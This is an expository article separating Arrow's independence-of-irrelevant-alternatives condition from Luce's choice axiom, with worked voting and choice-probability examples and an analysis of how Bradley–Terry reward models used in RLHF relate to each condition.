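# Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives and Luce's choice axiom in preference models

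## What are the two conditions called independence of irrelevant alternatives?

Two different conditions in the theory of preference and choice are called independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the name in 1951 to a condition on group decisions, which limits how a group's ranking of some options may depend on its members' rankings. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the other condition in the late 1950s. It limits how the probabilities of choosing various options may change when the available options change. Writers in economics, psychology and computer science call either one IIA, often without saying which they mean. The names "Arrow's condition" and "Luce's axiom" avoid this ambiguity.

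The shared name has caused confusion in research on language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to fit a chatbot's answers to people's preferences. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) wrote that current RLHF algorithms rest on models that assume IIA. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) wrote that RLHF violates IIA. Both claims can be right, because the first is about Luce's axiom and the second is about Arrow's condition.

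### Alternatives, menus and profiles

An alternative is anything that people can rank or choose, such as a candidate in an election, a recipe, or a chatbot's response to a prompt. A menu is the set of alternatives available in a given choice. A ballot with three names is a menu of three, and a person picking the better of two chatbot responses has a menu of two.

Arrow's condition is about rankings. If several people each rank the same alternatives from best to worst, the list of all their rankings is called a profile. An aggregation rule turns each profile into a result for the group, which may be a ranking, a choice or a lottery over the alternatives. Majority voting is one such rule, and always doing what the eldest member wants is another. A rule has to cover many profiles, including ones that never occur, because a group normally chooses its rule before it knows its members' preferences.

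Luce's axiom is about the probability P(A, M) of choosing alternative A from a menu M. For each menu, these probabilities add up to 1. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) interprets P(A, M) as the proportion of times that "the decision maker(s)" chose A from M. As the optional plural indicates, the probabilities may describe one person whose choices vary from day to day, or a group of people whose preferences are fixed but differ from one another.

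### Arrow's condition

An aggregation rule satisfies Arrow's condition when the group's ranking of any two alternatives depends only on how each person ranks those two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the formal version that has become standard. Let f be the rule, let R and R\* be two profiles, and let R|{x, y} stand for what remains of R after one strikes out every alternative except x and y. Then for every pair x, y and all profiles R and R\* that the rule covers:

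if R|{x, y} = R\*|{x, y}, then f(R)|{x, y} = f(R\*)|{x, y}.

The Encyclopedia illustrates this with three people, three alternatives and two profiles. Each entry below runs from best to worst.

| | Profile R | Profile R\* |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| Person 2 | B, C, A | C, A, B |
| Person 3 | C, A, B | B, C, A |

Only B has moved. In both profiles person 1 prefers A to C, and the other two prefer C to A. A rule that satisfies Arrow's condition must therefore rank A against C the same way in both. Majority voting on pairs does so, because C beats A two votes to one in both.

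The Borda rule violates Arrow's condition. It ranks alternatives by their Borda scores, and an alternative's score is its average rate of winning pairwise comparisons against the others. With three people and two rivals, each alternative takes part in six comparisons. Under R, every alternative wins three of its six, so all three tie with a score of 1/2. Under R\*, B wins four, C wins three and A wins two. The group was indifferent between A and C and now ranks C above A, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and C.

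The set of alternatives stays the same throughout the example, and only people's opinion of the "irrelevant" alternative, B, changes. An alternative can be "irrelevant" in this sense and still be important. For the US presidential election of 2000, Arrow's condition requires that the group's ranking of Al Gore against George W. Bush not depend on what voters thought of Ralph Nader. The Encyclopedia reports Gerry Mackie's objection that Nader was on the ballot and so was relevant in any ordinary sense of the word.

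The condition also lets a rule treat different pairs of alternatives differently, because it requires consistency only from one profile to the next, separately for each pair. For example, a rule could rank one pair by simple majority but require two-thirds support to rank a constitutional amendment above the status quo. A rule can also compare two policies using facts other than preferences, such as how equally each distributes income.

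Arrow worded his condition in terms of choices from menus, which he called "environments". In this menu form, the group's choice from a menu depends only on people's preferences among that menu's members. If the group always chooses whatever it ranks highest, the menu form and the pairwise form are equivalent. Two profiles that agree on everything inside a menu agree on each pair in it, so the pairwise form gives the same group ranking of that menu and hence the same choice. Conversely, applying the menu form to two-member menus gives the pairwise form. The menu form compares choices from the same menu under two different profiles, not choices from two different menus.

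Arrow's condition is famous because of his theorem that, with more than two alternatives, no aggregation rule can meet both it and four other requirements. The rule must handle every possible profile. Its result must always be a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle. If everyone strictly prefers one alternative to another, the group must too. Finally, there must be no dictator, a person whose strict preferences the group's ranking follows whatever the others want. Majority voting meets Arrow's condition but does not always produce a ranking. In profile R, for example, the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a circle. The Borda rule always produces a ranking but violates Arrow's condition. Any rule that meets the other four requirements must also violate it, so a violation is not by itself evidence that the rule is badly designed.

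### Luce's axiom

Luce's axiom requires that the ratio of two alternatives' choice probabilities be the same in every menu that contains both. For menus M and M′ that both contain A and B:

P(A, M) / P(B, M) = P(A, M′) / P(B, M′),

wherever the ratios exist. Economists still call this "Luce's IIA", as *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) does.

Suppose that people who can choose only between A and B choose A 60% of the time, so the ratio of A to B is 1.5. If a third alternative, C, is added and people choose it half the time, Luce's choice axiom requires that ratio to stay the same, so they must choose A 30% of the time and B 20%.

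| | Menu {A, B} | Menu {A, B, C}, axiom holds | Menu {A, B, C}, axiom fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| B | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| C | not on offer | 50% | 50% |
| Ratio of A to B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

When the axiom holds, adding C reduces the shares of A and B by the same proportion. In the last column, C's whole share comes from A, which could happen if C is a close substitute for A and has little in common with B.

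Luce first stated the axiom as a product. The probability of choosing A from the large menu must equal the probability that the choice from that menu is in a smaller menu containing A, times the probability of choosing A when only the smaller menu is offered. In the example, A or B is chosen from the large menu half the time, and A is chosen from {A, B} 60% of the time, so A must be chosen from the large menu with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, prove that the product and ratio forms are equivalent even when some alternatives have probability zero.

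If no probability is zero, the axiom holds exactly when each alternative has a fixed positive weight and its choice probability is its share of the total weight on the menu. Weights of 3 for A, 2 for B and 5 for C reproduce the two columns in which the axiom holds. They also predict that people will choose B two times in seven from {B, C}, a menu nobody has tried yet.

Luce's axiom constrains choices only if some two alternatives appear together in more than one menu. If people only ever choose between pairs, A and B appear together only in the menu {A, B}, so there is no second ratio of their choice probabilities to compare with the first. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm therefore call the axiom "vacuous for binary choice". This matters for RLHF, where most of the data are choices between two responses.

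### How the two conditions differ

Arrow's condition compares what a rule does with two profiles. Luce's axiom compares what a chooser does with two menus.

| | Arrow's condition | Luce's axiom |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The alternatives, and each person's ranking of the two under comparison | The chooser, whether one person or a population, and the chooser's tastes |
| What varies | The profile: people's rankings of everything else | The menu |
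| Whose behaviour it restricts | The aggregation rule's | The chooser's, or that of a model of the chooser |
| Ordinal or numerical | Ordinal: who ranks what above what | Numerical: ratios of probabilities |
| Norm or description | A norm for group decisions | Both a norm of consistent choice and a testable description of behaviour |

Arrow chose to make his condition ordinal. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so his aggregation rules use only rankings. Luce's axiom, by contrast, depends on exact quantities. If A leads B by 60 to 40 when they are the only options and by 26 to 24 after C is added, A still ranks above B, but their ratio has changed, which violates the axiom.

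Arrow's condition and Luce's axiom are different ideas, not ordinal and numerical versions of the same one. In *The Choice Axiom of Luce and Stochastic Social Decisions*, Pattanaik and Barrett define both for a setting in which each person and the group have choice probabilities. Arrow's condition is a requirement on the rule that turns people's probabilities into the group's: if each person's probability of choosing x over y is the same in two profiles, the group's must be too. Luce's axiom is a requirement on each set of choice probabilities taken alone, whether a person's or the group's. In a note, Pattanaik and Barrett warn readers not to confuse the axiom with Arrow's "entirely different property".

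Pattanaik and Barrett then use the two conditions together. They assume that each person's probabilities, and the group's, satisfy Luce's axiom and regularity, which says that adding an alternative to a menu never raises the choice probability of one already there. They also require the rule to satisfy the probabilistic form of Arrow's condition and to respect unanimity. With three or more alternatives, the only rules that meet these requirements set the group's probabilities equal to one individual's, regardless of everyone else's. Replacing rankings with probabilities therefore doesn't avoid Arrow's result if Luce's axiom is also required.

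The difference in the last row of the table affects what a violation means. Arrow called his conditions "value judgments", and a rule that breaks one can be criticized as a way groups ought not to decide. Luce's axiom serves both as a norm and as a hypothesis about what people do. In a 1977 retrospective quoted by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, Luce saw its greatest strength in its role as "a canon of probabilistic rationality". As a hypothesis, it has a poor record. Pattanaik and Barrett find the axiom attractive as a norm for group choices but concede that experiments count against it as a description of individuals. When people's choices break the axiom, the usual conclusion is that the model is wrong, and it takes a further argument to show that the people made a mistake.

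### Where the conditions could apply in RLHF

In RLHF, developers recruit annotators to read a prompt with two responses from a language model and mark the one they prefer. The developers then train a reward model, a network that gives each response a numerical score, so that its scores predict the annotators' choices. They usually do this with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical version, in which this last step includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

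A condition could apply to the annotators, to the fitted reward model, or to the whole training procedure seen as an aggregation rule.

For annotators, the relevant condition is Luce's axiom, and whether it holds is an empirical question. The axiom requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two responses to stay the same when a third response is added. Pairwise comparisons cannot test this directly, but data in which annotators pick a favourite from a longer list can. Xu and colleagues note that researchers have begun to propose such formats. Arrow's condition does not apply to a single annotator, because it relates a group's ranking to the rankings of its members.

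The fitted reward model satisfies Luce's axiom by construction when its scores are used to predict choices from menus of any size, because a response keeps the same score whatever the alternatives are. This is true no matter how badly the annotators' own choices violate the axiom, and Xu and colleagues object to this mismatch. Arrow's condition does not apply to a single fitted model, because it compares the results of two profiles and a finished set of scores is the result of only one.

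Arrow's condition applies to the training procedure, which would have produced different scores from different annotators. The procedure violates the condition if two responses can trade places in the reward model's ranking when the annotators change only their opinion of a third. Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat RLHF as a function from preference profiles to probability distributions over responses, and Halpern and colleagues likewise describe fitting a reward model as implicit aggregation. This is an idealisation, because no annotator ranks every possible response, and real data sets hold a sparse sample of comparisons from a small part of the population. To isolate the aggregation rule, Halpern and colleagues assume that the share of people who prefer one response to another is known for every pair, and that the reward model can give each response any score.

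## How did different conditions come to share one name?

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash and the economist Kenneth Arrow each published a condition that economists now call independence of irrelevant alternatives, though only Arrow used the name. Nash's condition differs from Arrow's and is closely related to the axiom Luce published in 1959. Much of the later confusion comes from an example in Arrow's paper that tests something closer to Nash's condition than to his own.

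### Nash's condition on bargains

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what deal two rational people should reach when they could gain by cooperating in more than one way. The menu is the set of all deals open to them, including agreements to let a lottery decide. A solution picks one deal from every menu. Nash's seventh assumption is a form of contraction consistency. If the two people would settle on a deal from one menu, they would still settle on it if other deals were removed.

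In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine small possessions. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill keeps his box and Jack keeps his hat. On Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. If the box and the hat could not have been traded, there would have been fewer possible deals, but this one would still have been among them, so the assumption requires Bill and Jack to reach it again.

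Nash defended the assumption by imagining a preliminary agreement. If two people think a deal is fair when the full menu is available, they should be willing to promise to consider only a smaller menu that includes it. They should then reach the same deal from the smaller menu. Nash's proof that the solution is the deal with the largest product of gains also relies heavily on the assumption. Nash first enlarged the menu to a symmetrical one, where his other assumptions determine the answer directly. He then shrank it back to the original, using this assumption to show that the answer stays the same.

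Bill's and Jack's tastes stay the same while the menu varies. Nash's theory includes a restriction resembling Arrow's, but it comes from the definition of a solution, not from the seventh assumption. A solution depends only on the utilities of the deals on the menu, so Bill's opinion of an unavailable deal cannot affect it.

Nash numbered the assumption but did not name it, and later economists called it independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Peters and Wakker (1991), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, credit Nash with "the well-known" IIA condition. They suggest that this condition on two bargainers resembles a condition on one person because Nash's argument may rest on treating the pair as a single decision-maker whose choices ought to be consistent. In their setting, choices satisfy Nash's condition exactly when a single "at least as good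 as" relation explains them all. That relation need not be a ranking, since their two-person example contains a cycle of four deals, each preferred to the next and the last preferred to the first.

The same paper by Nash contains another condition with a confusingly similar name, the "independence condition" for lotteries. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, trace it to Nash and Jacob Marschak, who both published it in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*. Under this condition, if you are indifferent between two prizes, replacing one with the other in a lottery makes the lottery no better or worse. The condition does not concern menus or groups.

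### From bargains to a single chooser

The statistician Herman Chernoff applied contraction consistency to individual decisions under uncertainty, requiring that an option that is best in some set remain best in any subset containing it. His paper came out in 1954, though Fishburn and Wakker date its first version to 1949. Also in 1954, Roy Radner and Marschak published a note on decision criteria that included a condition of this kind, under a name much like Arrow's.

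The requirement rules out some plausible ways of making decisions, such as minimax regret. An option's regret is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in the same circumstances, and minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose a farmer must choose a crop without knowing the weather.

| Crop | Payoff in a dry year | Payoff in a wet year | Largest regret, menu {A, B} | Largest regret, menu {A, B, C} |
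|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 12 | not on offer | 8 |

The farmer picks A when only A and B are available. Crop C does so well in wet years that adding it makes A look much worse, and the farmer switches to B. Contraction consistency rules this out, because the farmer chooses B from all three crops but rejects it when only A and B are available.

Some violations are reasonable. Blin (1976), in *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives*, adapts an example from Luce and Howard Raiffa about a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant. Offered steak or spaghetti, the diner orders steak as the safer choice. On hearing that there is also lobster, the diner concludes that the restaurant must be good and orders spaghetti instead. The diner switched because the presence of lobster on the menu was evidence about the other dishes.

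Luce's axiom is a probabilistic condition whose product form reduces to contraction consistency when every probability is 0 or 1. The product form expresses the probability of choosing A from a large menu as the product of two factors, one of which is the probability of choosing A from a smaller menu. If someone is certain to choose A from the large menu, the product is 1, so both factors must be 1 and that person is also certain to choose A from the smaller menu.

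Some of this also applies to probabilistic choices. If Luce's axiom holds and A is the most probable choice from a menu, A is also the most probable choice from any smaller menu that contains it, because the ratios between A's probability and those of its rivals stay the same. Luce added the requirement that the ratios be exactly preserved, not just that A remain the most probable choice. Checking this takes a lot of data. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note that Luce's original characterization of his model requires choice probabilities for every possible menu.

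### Arrow's deleted candidate

Arrow used the name in a 1950 paper, *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, a year before his famous book. He gave it to the third of his five conditions, which he stated in its menu form. This form compares the group's choices from one menu under two profiles.

Arrow introduced the condition with the example of an election in which a candidate dies after voters have submitted their ranked lists. He wrote that the group should surely decide by "blotting out completely the dead candidate's name" and looking only at how people ranked the others. Otherwise the result could depend on whether the candidate died before or after the vote.

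He then gave an example of a method that fails, the rank-order voting used in many clubs. Three people vote on four candidates. A first place is worth 4 points, a second place 3, a third place 2 and a last place 1. The first two voters rank the candidates x, y, z, w, and the third ranks them z, w, x, y, so x wins. Arrow argued that deleting y should make no difference, particularly since all three voters prefer x to y, but x and z tie if y is deleted.

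The first two columns of results below show Arrow's example, with places worth 3, 2 and 1 points when only three candidates remain. The last column shows a variation in which y stays in the race but every voter ranks y last.

| | Arrow's ballots | y deleted, points recomputed | y still running, but last on every ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters 1 and 2 | x, y, z, w | x, z, w | x, z, w, y |
| Voter 3 | z, w, x, y | z, w, x | z, w, x, y |
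| Points for x | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Points for y | 7 | not running | 3 |
| Points for z | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Points for w | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Winner | x | x and z tie | x and z tie |

Arrow compares the first column with the second. The menu shrinks from four candidates to three, and nobody's preferences change. But his condition compares two profiles for the same candidates.

Comparing the first column with the last tests Arrow's condition. All four candidates are running in both, and each voter ranks x, z and w in the same order. The only difference is that the first two voters have moved y from second place to fourth. This changes the result between x and z from a 10–8 lead for x to a tie at 10. Rank-order voting therefore violates Arrow's condition, but this comparison shows it, not the deletion of a candidate.

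Arrow's own text contains both ideas. He first requires that a group's choice from a set be independent of "the very existence" of alternatives outside it, "just as for a single individual", which sounds like a condition on menus. A few lines later, he requires that the choice be independent of people's preferences for those alternatives, which is a condition on profiles. Later in the section, he correctly explains that his first condition makes choices consistent when the available alternatives vary and people's rankings stay fixed, while the second and third "suppose a fixed set of alternatives" and restrict what may happen when people's values change.

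### How critics separated the conditions

Arrow repeated the story of the dead candidate in his 1951 book, and critics took about two decades to sort the matter out. According to Blin, Charles Plott and Bengt Hansson both noticed that Arrow's illustration had no bearing on his condition. In a 1973 paper, Hansson also argued that Arrow had confused his condition with another one. That same year, Paramesh Ray compared Arrow's condition with others of the same name in economics and psychology, including Radner and Marschak's condition and Luce's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with Arrow's critics but cites Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman, who took the contrary view in 1991.

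Hansson also criticized a second argument for the condition, which Arrow added in the 1963 edition of his book. Arrow argued that one could ideally observe people's preferences among the available alternatives, but never their preferences among unavailable ones, so a group should not rely on the latter. Hansson replied that this argument covers only the menu that the group faces. Arrow's condition applies to every possible menu, including a pair of candidates taken from a longer ballot. In that case, the preferences that the condition requires the group to ignore can be observed on the ballots.

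Blin thought "independence of preferences for irrelevant alternatives" would be a better name. The added words make clear that the condition does not concern the death of a candidate.

Blin did see one way the available alternatives could become relevant, which is that people might rank the remaining alternatives differently when one is removed. The diner who hears about the lobster does this, and a voter trying to manipulate an election may too. The change in the menu then changes the profile, and Arrow's condition applies to the change in the profile.

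An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows such manipulation under the Borda rule, with the same points as in Arrow's election. One voter ranks four candidates A, B, C, D, and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter dishonestly moves B to last place, B drops to 9 points and A wins. The candidates have not changed, and each ballot still ranks A and B in the same order. Under a rule that satisfied Arrow's condition, the false ballot could not have changed the group's ranking of A and B.

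Blin considered this the best reason to want the condition. He cited Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, who proved in the 1970s that with three or more alternatives, the only voting procedures under which no voter can ever gain by casting a dishonest ballot are dictatorial. Satterthwaite also showed that procedures immune to manipulation correspond to rules that satisfy Arrow's condition and respect unanimity. This is a stronger defence of the condition than the story of the dead candidate. However, it does not fix the problem with Arrow's numerical example, because the voters there rank x, z and w exactly as they did before y was deleted.

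Blin also argued that the condition was almost two centuries old. After Jean-Charles de Borda persuaded the French Academy of Sciences to adopt his points system, the Marquis de Condorcet objected that voters could easily manipulate it. Borda answered that his system was only for honest men. Condorcet treated a ranking of three candidates as three separate statements, one about each pair, and wanted the result for a pair to depend only on the statements about that pair. Arrow later proposed the same condition without knowing of Condorcet's version. More speculatively, Blin interpreted Condorcet's writing about discovering a group's "true" preferences as a wish to prevent manipulation.

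### What a single group ordering adds

The story of the dead candidate still appeals to many readers because Arrow combined his third condition with another assumption. He assumed that a group has one ordering of all the alternatives and chooses from any menu whatever it ranks highest. Together, the two assumptions have consequences that neither has alone.

One way to use rank-order points is to count them once, over all four candidates, and keep the resulting order even if a candidate drops out. On Arrow's ballots the order is x, z, y, w, so the group still picks x if y dies. Deleting candidates never reorders the rest, so contraction consistency holds. But the method violates the menu form of Arrow's condition. If every voter moves y to last place, the choice from {x, z, w} changes from x alone to a tie between x and z, although no voter's ranking of those three has changed.

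In the second method, the group recounts the points for each menu, using only the candidates on it. The choice from a menu then depends only on people's preferences among its members, as the menu form requires. But contraction consistency fails. When y is deleted, z ties with x for first place among the remaining three candidates, but when w is deleted as well, z loses to x by 5 points to 4.

| | Points counted once, over all candidates | Points recounted for each menu |
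|---|---|---|
| Menu form of Arrow's condition | Violated | Satisfied |
| Contraction consistency | Satisfied | Violated |

Arrow switches between the two methods in his example without saying so. He took x's victory from the full count and the tie from a recount. The first method alone would not have produced a tie, because the group would have kept its original order. Deleting y does not violate contraction consistency, since x is still among the winners. It does show that no single ordering can produce both results, because x is strictly above z in one and level with z in the other.

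If a rule meets both requirements, the menu form of Arrow's condition is equivalent to the pairwise form, and the group's pairwise rankings determine its choice from every menu. Arrow concluded that every method satisfying his conditions is, in a generalized sense, a form of voting on pairs. Blin restated this as a lemma and noted that, once there is a group ordering, there is no need to look at menus of more than two alternatives.

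A rule like this ranks the survivors the same way whether a candidate dies before or after the vote, provided that the group applies the same pairwise rankings to the shortened ballots. The group already has a ranking for each pair of survivors, and none of those rankings depends on opinions of the dead candidate. Arrow's intuition about the story was therefore reasonable for his assumptions taken together, but he was mistaken to use it to illustrate the third condition alone.

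Contraction consistency comes from the group ordering, which is a separate assumption from Arrow's condition, so the link does not turn Arrow's condition into a condition on menus. Pattanaik and Barrett likewise had to assume Luce's axiom separately from their version of Arrow's condition.

### Why the name still misleads

Luce encouraged readers to identify his choice axiom with Arrow's condition. In his 1977 retrospective he called the axiom "a natural probabilistic formulation" of Arrow's principle, a description that would fit Nash's condition or Chernoff's much better. Economists and neuroscientists have since called Luce's axiom "independence of irrelevant alternatives" (IIA) without qualification. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017), for example, use "IIA" for the rule that characterizes Luce's model. Researchers who work on reward models have inherited this ambiguous abbreviation.

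A popular online encyclopedia still describes the different versions of IIA as "generally equivalent under mild conditions". This is partly true of the conditions that vary the menu. Peters and Wakker list several of these, including Luce's 1959 condition, that are equivalent to Nash's in their setting. But they describe that setting as restrictive. The chooser must pick exactly one alternative from each menu, and the overlap of any two menus must itself be a menu. Their list does not include Arrow's condition on group decisions. They cite a 1959 paper by Arrow, but it concerns the consistency of a single chooser across menus.

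The claim of equivalence cannot extend to Arrow's condition, because each of the two ways of counting rank-order points satisfies one requirement and violates the other. The example uses ordinary ballots and only four candidates, so no mild condition would exclude it.

The same encyclopedia entry defines IIA for elections by what happens when a new candidate joins the race, and credits Arrow with proving that no reasonable ranked voting system can satisfy it. Its supporting argument uses a single profile in which majority preferences form a cycle. Whoever wins the three-way race, a majority prefers some rival, who would win if the third candidate dropped out. This proves that no method can both follow the majority in every two-way race and satisfy contraction consistency. But the argument does not apply to Arrow's condition, which majority voting on pairs satisfies and which a single profile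 cannot test.

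## What does a Bradley–Terry model take from Luce's axiom?

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the Bradley–Terry model for analysing paired comparisons in 1952, seven years before Luce's book on the choice axiom. Luce's axiom implies their formula for pairs and extends it to menus of any size. The formula for pairs doesn't imply this extension, and data on pairs can't show whether the extension is right.

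### From constant ratios to rewards

Suppose that there are finitely many alternatives, that every choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, and that Luce's axiom holds. Let U be the menu of all the alternatives. Define each alternative's value as the probability that people choose it from U:

v(A) = P(A, U).

Every value is positive. Now take any smaller menu M that contains A. By the axiom, the ratio between two members of M is the same in M as in U, so for every B in M:

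P(B, M) = P(A, M) × v(B) / v(A).

Add up these equations over all the members of M. The left-hand sides sum to 1, because the probabilities for a menu always do. The right-hand sides sum to P(A, M) / v(A) times the total value of the menu. Rearranging gives

P(A, M) = v(A) / (total value of the members of M).

People therefore choose each alternative in proportion to its value. Conversely, if they choose in proportion to value, the ratio of A's probability to B's is v(A) / v(B) in every menu, so Luce's axiom holds. The weights of 3, 2 and 5 in the earlier example were such values, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 would have worked just as well because only proportions matter. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits Luce with proving that the values are unique except for their scale.

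A reward is the logarithm of a value. If r(A) = ln v(A), then v(A) = e^r(A), and the formula becomes

P(A, M) = e^r(A) / (sum of e^r(B) over all B in M).

Machine-learning researchers call this formula the softmax, and economists call it the multinomial logit model. Logarithms are convenient because a neural network can output any real number, while values must be positive. Multiplying every value by the same positive constant adds that constant's logarithm to every reward. This leaves the predictions unchanged because they depend only on differences between rewards, so a reward of 7 is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

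For a menu of two, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) gives

P(A, {A, B}) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

In the Bradley–Terry model, two alternatives with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If one alternative's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88%.

In RLHF, the arbitrary constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm prove that choices determine the relative values of two alternatives only if a chain of overlapping menus connects them. Annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so no chain connects a response to one prompt with a response to another. Adding 10 to every reward for one prompt would not change how well the rewards fit the comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that annotators should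 also compare responses to different prompts, which would create the missing chains.

### When a probability is 0 or 1

The derivation divides by choice probabilities, so it fails if one of them is 0. Suppose everyone prefers A to both B and C, and 75% prefer B to C. No positive values reproduce these preferences, because A's value would have to be infinitely larger than the others'. Giving B and C a value of zero doesn't work either, because it loses the 3-to-1 preference for B over C.

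Yellott excludes such cases by assumption, as Luce's original characterization did. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm allow them by splitting choice into two steps. First, some alternatives in a menu drop out, and then people choose each of the rest with probability proportional to its value. In the example, B and C drop out whenever A is available, and have values of 3 and 1 when it isn't. A's value could be any positive number, because people always choose A when it is available.

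The standard Bradley–Terry model has no first step. The logistic function approaches 1 without reaching it, so a larger gap between two rewards always fits a unanimous preference slightly better, and no finite gap fits best. But unanimity in a small sample is weak evidence of unanimity in the population. If 80% of people prefer A to B, five annotators out of five will choose A about a third of the time.

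### What pairwise data can test

Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of A over B are v(A) / v(B). If the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C, the odds for A over C must be 6 to 1, because B's value cancels:

v(A) / v(C) = v(A) / v(B) × v(B) / v(C) = 2 × 3 = 6.

In a Bradley–Terry model, if A is preferred to B 67% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, then A must be preferred to C 86% of the time. The reward gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C.

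This is Luce's product rule, usually written with the three alternatives in a circle. In three independent choices, the probability of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A must equal the probability of choosing the opposite way each time. With the odds above, both probabilities are 1/14. As Alós-Ferrer and Mihm put it, choices may sometimes be intransitive, but neither direction around the circle can be more likely than the other.

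If the product rule holds for every three alternatives, Bradley–Terry fits all the pairs exactly. We can give one alternative, C, the value v(C) = 1 and give every other alternative a value equal to its odds against C. By the product rule, the odds of A over B equal the odds of A over C times the odds of C over B, which is v(A) / v(B). Pairwise data can therefore test only this rule. Ten alternatives have 45 pairwise probabilities but only nine independent differences in reward, so the test can be demanding.

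Majority cycles violate the product rule. In profile R from the first section, two of three people prefer A to B, and two of three prefer B to C. The rule therefore requires odds of 4 to 1 for A over C, but the actual odds are 1 to 2. No rewards fit these data exactly, so training can only produce a compromise. When all pairs are equally common in the data, the fitted rewards rank the alternatives by their Borda scores, which matters for Arrow's condition.

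Many RLHF data sets cannot be used to test the product rule, because the test requires a closed circle of comparisons. Sun and colleagues describe typical data in which each response appears in only one comparison. Such data contain no closed circles, so some set of rewards would fit any answers the annotators gave. A reward model can still predict new comparisons badly, because the network has to give similar texts similar rewards. But it is then hard to tell whether the Bradley–Terry formula or the network is at fault.

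Larger menus make more tests possible. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, A beats D more often than B does, so A must have a higher value than B under Luce's model. If people also choose B more often than A from {A, B, C}, B must have the higher value. The two results contradict the model, although nobody has compared A with B as a pair.

### A violation that pairs cannot show

A population's choices can pass every pairwise test and still violate Luce's axiom. Suppose half the people give A, B and C the values 4, 2 and 1, and the other half give them 1, 2 and 4. Each person's choices obey the axiom.

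| Menu | First half | Second half | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | A 2/3, B 1/3 | A 1/3, B 2/3 | A 1/2, B 1/2 |
| {B, C} | B 2/3, C 1/3 | B 1/3, C 2/3 | B 1/2, C 1/2 |
| {A, C} | A 4/5, C 1/5 | A 1/5, C 4/5 | A 1/2, C 1/2 |
| {A, B, C} | A 4/7, B 2/7, C 1/7 | A 1/7, B 2/7, C 4/7 | A 5/14, B 4/14, C 5/14 |

Every pairwise probability in the population is one half, so Bradley–Terry fits exactly, with the same reward for all three alternatives. The softmax then predicts that people will choose each alternative a third of the time from the full menu. They actually choose A and C about 36% of the time each, and B about 29%. The ratio of A's choice probability to B's rises from 1 to 5/4 when C is added.

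When C is added, it takes 4/7 of the second half's choices but only 1/7 of the first half's, so most of the remaining choices between A and B come from the first half, which favours A. A mixture of people who each obey Luce's axiom may not obey it as a whole, because a new alternative can attract some of them much more than others.

The perfect fit depends on the two groups being the same size. If three-quarters of the people belonged to the first group, the odds would be 7 to 5 for A over B and for B over C. The product rule would then predict that 66% of people prefer A to C, but the true figure would be 65%. Detecting this violation from pairwise data would require a very large sample.

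Pairwise choices can hide stronger disagreement just as well. If one half values the three alternatives at 100, 10 and 1 and the other half values them at 1, 10 and 100, every pair still splits evenly, but B's share of the full menu falls to 9%. If everyone valued the alternatives equally, the pairs would also split evenly, but B's share would be a third. A compromise that everyone finds acceptable but few people love can therefore do well in pairs and badly on a longer menu.

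More comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish these populations. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a similar example with two equally common types of user who each follow Bradley–Terry. It also proves that, without information about who gave which answer, no estimator that minimizes an average loss over the data can reliably recover how much users' reward differences vary. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) likewise argues that a better estimator cannot recover distinctions that anonymous two-way choices do not contain.

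Collecting different data could help. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* considers repeating questions to the same annotator and letting annotators decline to choose. In the example with values of 4, 2 and 1, a person asked twice about A and C would give the same answer 68% of the time if the two answers were independent given that person's values. If everyone valued the alternatives equally, the figure would be 50%. Rankings of three or more responses also contain information that pairwise comparisons lack. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that such rankings are needed to identify hidden types of annotator.

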